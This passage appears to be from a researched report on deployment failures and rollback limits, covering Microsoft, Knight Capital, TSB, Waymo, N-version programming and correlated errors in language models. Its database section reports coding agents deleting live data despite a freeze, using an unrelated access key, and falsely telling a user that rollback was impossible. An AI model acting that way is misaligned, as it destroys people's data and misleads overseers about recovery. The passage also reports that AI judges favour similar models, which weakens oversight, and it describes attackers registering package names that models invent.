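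Microsoft ruled out both AI tools and a cyberattack as causes. Outsiders cannot check this, and Microsoft sells AI programming tools, but the defect could have arisen without AI, since programmers caused lock contention long before AI systems wrote code. Worryingly, recovery took a day even though Microsoft had engineers who could read the defective code.

### Why ordinary rollback did not help

Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a defect that was several months old. He mentioned rollback, flighting (Microsoft's term for releasing a change to selected groups) and feature flags (switches that turn new code on or off without installing anything). He did not explain why they failed, but returning to the version from before July would also have removed later improvements and security fixes.

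A team also has to know which change to reverse. During a canary release, the newest change is the most likely cause of a defect. If a system receives one change a day, a 100-day-old defect has 100 possible causes. Halving the list with each test would find the right one in seven tests, but every test would have to recreate the load that triggers the defect.

Microsoft's engineers first had to find out whether the load on each working server was high because traffic had grown or because other servers were no longer available. This took them three hours. The information they needed was scattered across several systems, and they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, according to internal memos cited by IBTimes UK.

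Engineers then wrote an update that reverted the connection-handling code and left later changes in place. They could do this because they understood the code well enough to change only the faulty part. A team that did not understand its code might have had to ask an AI system for the repair and install it during the outage without being able to check it.

Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and put it back. But the first servers to return received all the waiting traffic and locked up again. In the example, a 21st working server would receive 400 requests. Even a repaired server can handle only 150, so at least 56 would have to be running to manage the full load. This may be why Microsoft, according to iTnews, repaired servers in large blocks, in some cases more than half of a region at a time. An emergency repair like this can't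 go through the small stages that Microsoft would normally use for a new change.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner because, unlike Exchange Online, they could move to the other gateway. Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails. Mail systems keep retrying messages they cannot deliver, and Exchange Online normally does so for 24 hours. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and left a backlog, which made that limit dangerously short, so Microsoft extended it to 48 hours. This kept the irreversible harm (I in the damage formula) small for email, but not for patients whose operations or cancer referrals were delayed.

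Microsoft now plans to add load shedding and faster recovery, and has set itself a target of resolving future incidents within an hour.

### Failures that depend on scale

Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* calls the July flaw a scalability defect. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa et al., 2017) examines a related group of latent defects in software that runs on many computers. These defects typically cause symptoms in large deployments but not in small or medium ones.

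Such defects often involve work that grows faster than the system does. For instance, if every computer regularly sends a message to every other, 10 computers send 90 messages and 1,000 computers send 999,000, which is 11,100 times as many. A canary release to ten computers in a small test system would reveal nothing unusual.

Testing on 1,000 real computers is expensive, so Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues propose imitating a large system on a single machine. Their method replaces long calculations with pauses of the same length and supplies results recorded earlier. This could expose the growing number of messages, but it seems less suitable for Microsoft's defect, because a paused task does not compete for processor time as a real one would.

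*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. Before such a failure, the system works normally but is in a vulnerable state, where a large enough disturbance can push it into a self-sustaining overload. Many companies run their systems in this state on purpose, because keeping enough spare capacity to avoid it is expensive.

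Repeated requests are a common cause of outages that continue after the original fault is fixed. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's program sends it once more. A brief network fault makes all requests fail, so the service soon receives 1,400 a second. This overload makes every answer arrive too late, so the programs keep repeating their requests even after the network is working again. The service recovers only when new requests fall below 500 a second, because each is sent twice and the total must stay below 1,000. At any load between 500 and 1,000, the service can work normally until a brief fault causes an overload that persists.

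Microsoft's outage fits this description. It continued through the North American night, when traffic should have been much lower. In the example with 100 servers, suppose that traffic falls by half to 4,200 requests and the 14 missing servers return. The 34 working servers must still handle 124 requests each, well above the limit of 95. Both triggers are gone, but the system cannot recover without load shedding, a repair or the return of many servers at once. Once most servers had failed, moving Teams back to its own gateway would therefore probably not have ended the outage.

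### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks a person at a remote center to confirm its decision. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but that a surge in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

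Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. Suppose that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 40 a minute. Each moving car reaches a dark traffic light every two minutes and asks for help at one in five, which means one request every 10 minutes. The team can then keep up with as many as 400 cars. With 1,000 cars, it initially receives 100 requests a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off at 600 stopped cars, each waiting 15 minutes for an answer.

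A trial with 100 cars, however long, would have found the confirmations safe and quick. Unlike Microsoft's servers, the cars would recover once the traffic lights came back on, because they would no longer need confirmations. Waymo decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Any step in which people approve an AI system's actions can likewise work in a small trial but become a bottleneck when many copies of the system need approval at once.

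### Trials that could have revealed the faults

Microsoft could have found the lock contention by running real traffic on its newest machines and increasing it until they failed. It could also have given a few canary servers more than their normal share of live traffic. In the example, five canary servers with 25% more traffic than usual would have received 100 requests each and locked up in July. The other 95 servers could then have handled all the traffic at only 84 requests each. An equally loaded control group running the old code would have shown that the change caused the lockup. Either test requires an estimate of how much load a server might face on a bad day.

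Engineers could have tested Teams' switch to the shared gateway in a drill, moving its traffic there at peak time while they were watching and could move it back. With this defect, however, a full drill might have caused the outage it was meant to prevent. It would be safer to test the barriers between groups first, by taking one small group out of service at night and watching where its traffic goes. The drill could then start with a small share of the traffic in one region.

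Recovery is harder to rehearse, because a live test would mean disabling 80% of an email service while people are using it. But the restart problem depends mainly on the number of requests per server, so a closed copy with ten servers and 840 simulated requests could reveal it. Waymo could similarly have sent its remote staff as many simulated requests as its whole fleet might produce, without stopping any cars.

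Dangerous combinations of conditions are harder to find. A team that lists 50 conditions that might matter, such as maintenance, a routing fault or a busy morning, would need 19,600 trials to test every group of three. Overloading a few servers avoids much of this work, because it covers every combination whose only effect is to increase the load. Microsoft would have needed to predict only that something might one day push the load on each server about a fifth above normal, not that Teams would switch gateways during maintenance.

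## Rollbacks that failed, from Knight Capital to deleted databases

Microsoft could not use ordinary rollback in November 2026 because the defect was several months old. Rollback can also fail within minutes of a release, because the old version may do more harm than the new one, the release system may be too broken to restore it, or somebody may have deleted the data it needs. Rollback also cannot recover money that a company has already paid out.

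### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything activated it.

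In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had previously turned Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages, on a few of its eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server and nobody noticed. Installing the code in stages was unlikely to reveal the mistake, because presumably no order carried the flag until the program opened.

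On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's staff saw a huge position building up but did not know why. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the router spread its orders evenly, this rollback raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one eighth to all. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order.

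The old code had been harmless for years only because no order carried its flag. Knight restored the old program while its other systems kept sending the flag, so a safe rollback would have had to remove the flag as well. A team that does not understand a program will struggle to know what else has been changed to work with it. In an emergency, such a team may do better to switch the program off than to restore the previous version. The SEC faults Knight for giving its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

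Two other controls that Knight lacked would have worked without any knowledge of the code. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A comparison would have shown thousands of trades for a single order. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop the trading. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost roughly 7% of that. If trading had stopped exactly at the limit, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000.

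### Microsoft's release system in 2020

Azure Active Directory checks logins for Microsoft's services and many other companies' programs. Microsoft normally releases changes to it over several days through five rings of servers. The first ring contains no customer data, the next serves only Microsoft staff, and customers come last. On 28 September 2020, an update meant for the first ring went to all five at once and made servers crash when they started. In the Americas, only 17% of login attempts succeeded for most of the outage.

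Microsoft's *RCA* (2020), its root cause analysis, attributes this to a latent defect in the release system. The system misread the deployment metadata, the records of which servers should get which version. Monitoring detected the failure within five minutes, and engineers knew the cause and started the automatic rollback 37 minutes after the update. The rollback failed because it needed the same metadata, which the defect had corrupted. Engineers began changing the settings by hand 45 minutes later, without the release system, and took 72 minutes to finish. Most customers could log in again after almost three hours.

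CRN's *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage* reports that Microsoft's preliminary analysis listed "three separate and unrelated issues": the faulty update, the error that sent it everywhere, and a defect in the rollback. The later analysis traces the last two to a single defect, so the rollback was likely to fail just when Microsoft needed it. In the damage formula, that defect raised both the share of users exposed and the reversal time.

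Microsoft corrected the defect, added a way to restore the last good copy of the metadata, and began rehearsing rollbacks more often and more widely. It had not finished rebuilding the release system when logins failed again in March 2021. Microsoft concedes in its *Notification* that a backup login service, which it had been extending since the first outage, did not help. The backup could issue the digital passes that users receive when they log in, but programs still depended on the failed service to check them.

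A rollback is more dependable if it shares little with the release system. A team can keep the old version and written instructions for installing it somewhere the release system cannot change. Microsoft's engineers ended the outage because they could still do by hand what the system normally did.

### Databases that coding agents deleted

Knight and Microsoft still had the data they needed to roll back. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

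The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY (2025), though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback also reverses changes to the database. A user who believed the agent might have abandoned data that was easy to recover. People should check the backups themselves after an agent has done damage, because its account of what remains is only a guess.

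Replit responded by automatically separating the databases developers use for testing from the live ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, seemed to lose its backups as well. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

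The volume contained the live database and its backups, and a single request deleted everything in nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect their cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

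The customer had its data back by 27 April, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab also says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that all the data was recovered. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who haven't set up any, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. He implies, but doesn't say, that the data came from a disaster backup.

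Other customers would be unwise to count on such a rescue. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Only deletions made on Railway's website could be undone, and only within 48 hours. It is unclear whether that customer ever got the data back.

Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it now keeps volumes for 48 hours after deletion, however the customer deletes them. This would have let PocketOS recover its data, because Crane raised the alarm almost at once. But if a company's agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the recovery period will have ended.

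Keeping a backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete is safer. Storing copies in different places isn't enough if one account controls them all. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, and the copies in Google's other regions did not help. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with a different company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

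### Splitting a name field in two

Even a perfect backup goes out of date as soon as people start using the new version. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) points out that a machine can easily restore an old script, but undoing changes to data and its structure may require manual work.

Suppose a shop stores each customer's full name in one field called `name`. A new version of its software splits every name at the last space, saves the parts in separate fields for first and last names, and deletes `name`. The shop, which gains 500 customers a day, releases this version on Monday at noon. On Thursday at noon somebody discovers that the new version miscalculates discounts.

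The old version cannot run on the new data because it looks for a field that no longer exists. If the shop restores Monday's backup, it loses 1,500 customer records and every order and change of address since then. If it keeps the current data, somebody has to write a program that rebuilds `name` from the two parts, and the discounts are still wrong in the meantime. That program would be simple here, but if the new version had merged two fields into one, nobody could reliably tell whether "Maria Garcia Lopez" has one first name or two.

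Engineers avoid this problem by making the change in several releases, a sequence known as expand, migrate and contract. It extends the two-release method that AWS uses for compressed data.

| Phase | Change | Program reads | Program writes | Can the original version run again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | Add two empty fields | `name` | `name` | Yes |
| Expand | Start filling the new fields | `name` | All three | Yes |
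| Migrate | Copy existing names into them | `name` | All three | Yes |
| Migrate | Start using the new fields | New fields | All three | Yes |
| Contract | Stop filling `name` | New fields | New fields | Only after a repair of recent records |
| Contract | Delete `name` | New fields | New fields | Only after a repair of all records |

During a staged rollout, some servers still run the original version and fill only `name`. The team must wait until every server fills all three fields before it copies the existing names, or it will miss some customers. If it later returns to the original version, the new fields go out of date whenever a customer changes names, so the team has to copy the names again before trying the new version again.

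Rollback becomes difficult once the program stops filling `name` and the first new customer signs up, even though the field still exists. Before the program stops filling it, waiting requires little more than some storage and a slightly more complicated program. The team can wait for weeks, through a month-end or a busy season, though Microsoft's 2026 defect stayed hidden longer.

Some teams instead stop the service during the conversion so that no new records arrive. Dumitraș, who studies software upgrades, found that slow conversions and incompatible changes to the structure of data were the leading causes of planned downtime at Wikipedia. Stopping the service makes the conversion safer, but the shop's problem returns when the service reopens and new records arrive.

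### Evidence from 123 failed upgrades

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems that store or process data on many computers. They included only failures that depend on the upgrade itself, such as those that arise when the old and new versions exchange data, not bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation.

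About two thirds of the failures occurred because one version could not handle data the other had produced. The data passed through storage in 60% of these cases and through network messages in 40%. In one system, the new version read an old list of files, left out part of the information and later saved the incomplete list in its own format. When it tried to load that list, all the files were lost.

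Upgrade failures were unusually severe. In the study, 67% of them affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. Twenty of the upgrade failures lost or corrupted data. Developers caught only 37% of the bugs before release.

These figures don't measure how often rollback works. Zhang and colleagues took their cases from public bug reports, and they note that users who solve a problem by returning to the old version may never report it. The study probably undercounts successful rollbacks.

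Over 80% of the failures need only two consecutive versions to appear, and more than 70% can be triggered by running the projects' existing tests during an upgrade. But Han, P C and colleagues (2026) report in *UpFuzz* that a tool which reuses existing tests in this way reproduced only a third of the failures. Their own tool, which generates new tests and looks for unusual stored data, found 15 previously unknown incompatibilities in the latest stable versions of three of the systems. Four of these bugs lose or corrupt data, and the developers have confirmed eight of the 15. Since such bugs survive in mature programs that anyone can read, a generated program that nobody has read probably contains them too.

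### TSB's weekend move

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5.2 million customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a platform built for it by its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. Most of the move happened over a single weekend. The data arrived largely intact, but the platform began to fail when customers returned. As many as 1.9 million people could not use online or mobile banking, and the bank did not return to normal until December. British regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

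The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board, criticized the decision to move nearly all customers at once. It also found that the bank's technology supplier had tested only one of the platform's two data centers under load.

Once customers could make payments on the new platform, the records at Lloyds began to go out of date. To go back, TSB would have had to copy every payment, new account and changed address into the old system while millions of people kept using the new one. Repairing the new platform while it was in use was slow and painful, but by Monday it may well have been the better choice.

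If TSB had first moved 50,000 customers, about 1% of the total, staff might have been able to transfer their records back by hand. But the bank would have had to run two systems for longer and pass payments between them, which is expensive and can introduce errors. Moving everyone in a single weekend avoids those problems but leaves the bank dependent on the new system working the first time.

### Payments, messages and contracts

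A company can restore its own records but not other people's. When Crane restored the three-month-old backup, newer PocketOS customers vanished from his database, while the payment company Stripe kept charging them. Knight could not cancel most of its trades. The shares it had sold belonged to somebody else and it owed money for the ones it had bought, so it had to trade again at whatever price it could get. Rolling back software won't make a customer forget a false message, cancel a contract they have signed or end their attachment to a chatbot. Engineered organisms that have spread in the wild may be impossible to recall.

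In such cases people can only compensate for what has happened. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced a systematic way to do this in *Sagas* (1987). Databases usually treat a job as all or nothing, which can mean blocking access to the records it uses until it ends. That is impractical for jobs that last hours or days. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore divide a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect immediately, and give each step a compensating action C that makes up for it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

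T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either the whole job succeeds, or the system compensates for the steps already taken, starting with the latest.

Suppose a travel program reserves a hotel room, charges the customer €800 and then fails to book the flight. It refunds the €800 and cancels the room. But the hotel may have already turned away another guest, and the charge may have overdrawn the customer's account and triggered a €30 fee. The refund and cancellation are compensating actions, which undo the intended effect of a step but don't restore the earlier state of the world. The customer gets the €30 back only if whoever designed the refund planned for such fees.

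The order of the steps also affects how much damage a failure does. If the hotel is fully refundable and the flight is non-refundable, the program should reserve the room first and buy the flight last, so that no later step can fail and make the flight useless.

Compensating actions require a list of what a program does to the outside world, and nobody has that list for a program they cannot read. A team can get much of it by forcing every payment, message and order through a gate, a small program that people have written and checked. The gate records what goes out and to whom, so staff know what they have to put right. It can also cap total payments and hold each one for a day, so that the company can cancel it if somebody finds a fault in that time.

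While a delay like this lasts, some otherwise irreversible harm can still be undone, but the delay also slows correct payments. Stock orders usually cannot wait a day, so a cap on their total is more useful, such as the one Knight had set but not connected to its router.

### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback test like the one at AWS has to include data written by the new version. On a copy of the live system, the team lets the new version create and change records, then rolls back and checks whether the old version can read them and whether any are missing. The team then reinstalls the new version, because the old one may have left data that the new one mishandles. In the shop's case, running this test with one new customer would have revealed the problem with `name`.

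The copy should also include whatever sends work to the program. If Knight had rehearsed removing its new code and sent the servers only ordinary orders, all eight would have worked. Adding a few flagged orders would have exposed Power Peg.

Teams can also rehearse losing their tools and data. They can switch off the release system and restore the old version by hand, as Microsoft's engineers had to. They can also assume an agent has deleted everything its credentials allow, and try to rebuild the service from what is left. PocketOS would have learned from this exercise that the only backup it could reach was three months old.

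Larger databases take longer to restore. At 500 megabytes a second, a test database of 100 gigabytes takes a little over three minutes, while a live one of 10 terabytes takes over five and a half hours. A team that has practiced only on the test database may promise customers a faster recovery than it can deliver.

A successful rehearsal shows that the rollback worked once, with those versions and that data. The next change to the data format can break it, so teams with frequent releases need to repeat the rehearsal automatically. After 12 monthly rehearsals without a failure, a team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of rollbacks fail. By the 3/p rule, it would need about 300 successes in a row, under conditions like those of a real emergency, to lower that limit to 1%.

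## The Knight–Leveson experiment and shared flaws in AI-written code

Rolling back to the previous version doesn't help if that version has the same flaw. Two programs can share a flaw even if neither copies code from the other, because people who work separately on the same problem tend to make the same mistakes. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this for programs written by students, and recent experiments show it for AI systems. Shared flaws also weaken staged rollouts, because a team can limit how many of its own users are exposed but can't limit the exposure of other teams' users.

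### 27 programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea behind N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, a majority fails on about 3 inputs in a million.

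In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had revealed. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same flaws from all of them.

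Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use. They checked the results against those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In one pair, with a program from each university, one program failed on 2,297 inputs and the other on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were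 independent.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

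### The dispute over running several versions

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped invent the method, and three of his former students. The critics argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the main test. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which they found only two pairs of identical faults.

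Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had not tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can contain different mistakes in unrelated parts of their code and still fail together, because both mistakes affect the same awkward case. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, as Knight and Leveson report. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes that work.

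The critics also objected to the definition of failure. One of them argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, because otherwise the versions disagree and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. When two programs that controlled Swedish railway signals disagreed, the signals turned red. An aircraft can't stop in flight, although the Airbus A310 could disconnect the computers for its slats and flaps because the crew had backup procedures.

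Voting did help in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three failed on about 40, roughly an 18-fold reduction. Given the individual failure rates, groups of three independent programs would have failed on only about one, a reduction of more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers should not rely on voting for extreme reliability, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

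### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A program picked at random then fails on a random input with probability

p = E[θ]

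where E means the average over all inputs. If two people write their programs separately, both programs fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The programs fail independently, with probability p², only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failure more likely, even if the programmers have never heard of each other.

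Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate p is then 0.5%. If programs failed independently, two chosen at random would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. The actual figure is 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times as high. When one program fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.5% on inputs overall.

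The table compares this case with two others in which a single program is equally reliable.

| Hard inputs | Programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

In the last row, three programs that vote are no better than one. If 60% of programs failed on a hard input instead of half, voting would make the system worse than a single program, and adding more programs would make it even worse.

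Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case that they considered realistic. In it, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A team would need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, but it would think five were enough if it assumed that versions fail independently.

The formula gives an average over many possible pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also doesn't identify the hard inputs. If a team could find those inputs, fixing the programs would be more useful than relying on voting.

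### Shared errors in language models

Many language models learn from much of the same text, whereas programmers have different teachers and textbooks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

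More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, since two good models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared those ratings with their own. Again, the more accurate models differed from the researchers' ratings in more similar ways.

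They then simulated a labor market with up to 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor matches whom any good model should reject, but an applicant whom one model misjudges can't rely on the next firm's model to correct the mistake.

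None of these tasks involved writing code, but they do show the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) shows it too. It reports 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had failed independently, even a 70% failure rate for each would give only about a 2% chance of finding at least one question that they all got wrong.

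Shared errors also affect the AI systems that check other systems' work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

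similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%. But the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice test with known answers, and the Llama model had scored 51%.

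This is a reason to be wary of reviewers that run on the same model as the writer, as in the Bun port. A reviewer that runs on another company's model is probably better, but it may still approve a mistake it would have made itself.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding tools. The tools made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Of these attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 random tests, and Ron and colleagues ran those programs on a million inputs. The programs were mostly excellent, and 27 never failed.

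At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, raises the expected number and makes the correlation look weaker than in 1986. The 17 Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains them. If the specified radius is 8, a program with this flaw wrongly rejects the points.

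The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If that is what happened, the count of 429 leaves out most of the overlap, because an input on which 18 programs fail counts only once. The 18 programs form 153 pairs, which would have about 64,000 joint failures in total, compared with about 115 if the programs failed independently.

Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Much of the benefit comes from outvoting the one very poor program, which alone accounts for 218 of the original 387. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs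 shared the mistake about the circle.

The experiment covers one short program with a strong mathematical component, and Ron and colleagues made only one attempt with each combination of tool, model and language. Their experiment doesn't show how often agents share flaws in larger programs, such as payroll systems.

### Invented packages

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% of those from open models.

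An invented package name is dangerous because anybody can register it. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can query popular models on a large scale, collect the names that come up often and publish malicious packages under them. Because some names recur, attackers don't have to guess, and one registration can reach many developers who have asked similar questions.

Churilov repeated the study with five newer models and nearly 200,000 pieces of code, and checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they referenced, about the same as the best commercial models two years earlier. All five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 names. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries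 had since removed. Churilov asked each model each question only once, so his study shows how names recur across models and questions but not across repeats of the same question.

Before an attacker registers the name, installation fails and the developer notices. Afterwards, installation succeeds, so a test that checks only whether the package exists will pass. A canary release may not reveal the problem either, since the attacker can program the package to behave normally for months and then start the attack in every affected product at once.

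### What shared flaws do to a staged rollout

Suppose that 5,000 products each have 200,000 users, and that their developers all use AI systems that make the same mistake. Each team starts with a 1% canary and needs three hours to detect and reverse the flaw, which costs each exposed user one cent an hour. In each product, 2,000 users lose a total of $60, which the team may not think worth investigating. If the releases happen on the same day, 10 million users are exposed and the total damage is $300,000. In general, the number of exposed users is

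f₁N₁ + f₂N₂ + … + fₙNₙ

where each product has N users and exposes a share f of them. The canaries still reduce the damage a hundredfold compared with full release, but no team's 1% limit puts a ceiling on the sum.

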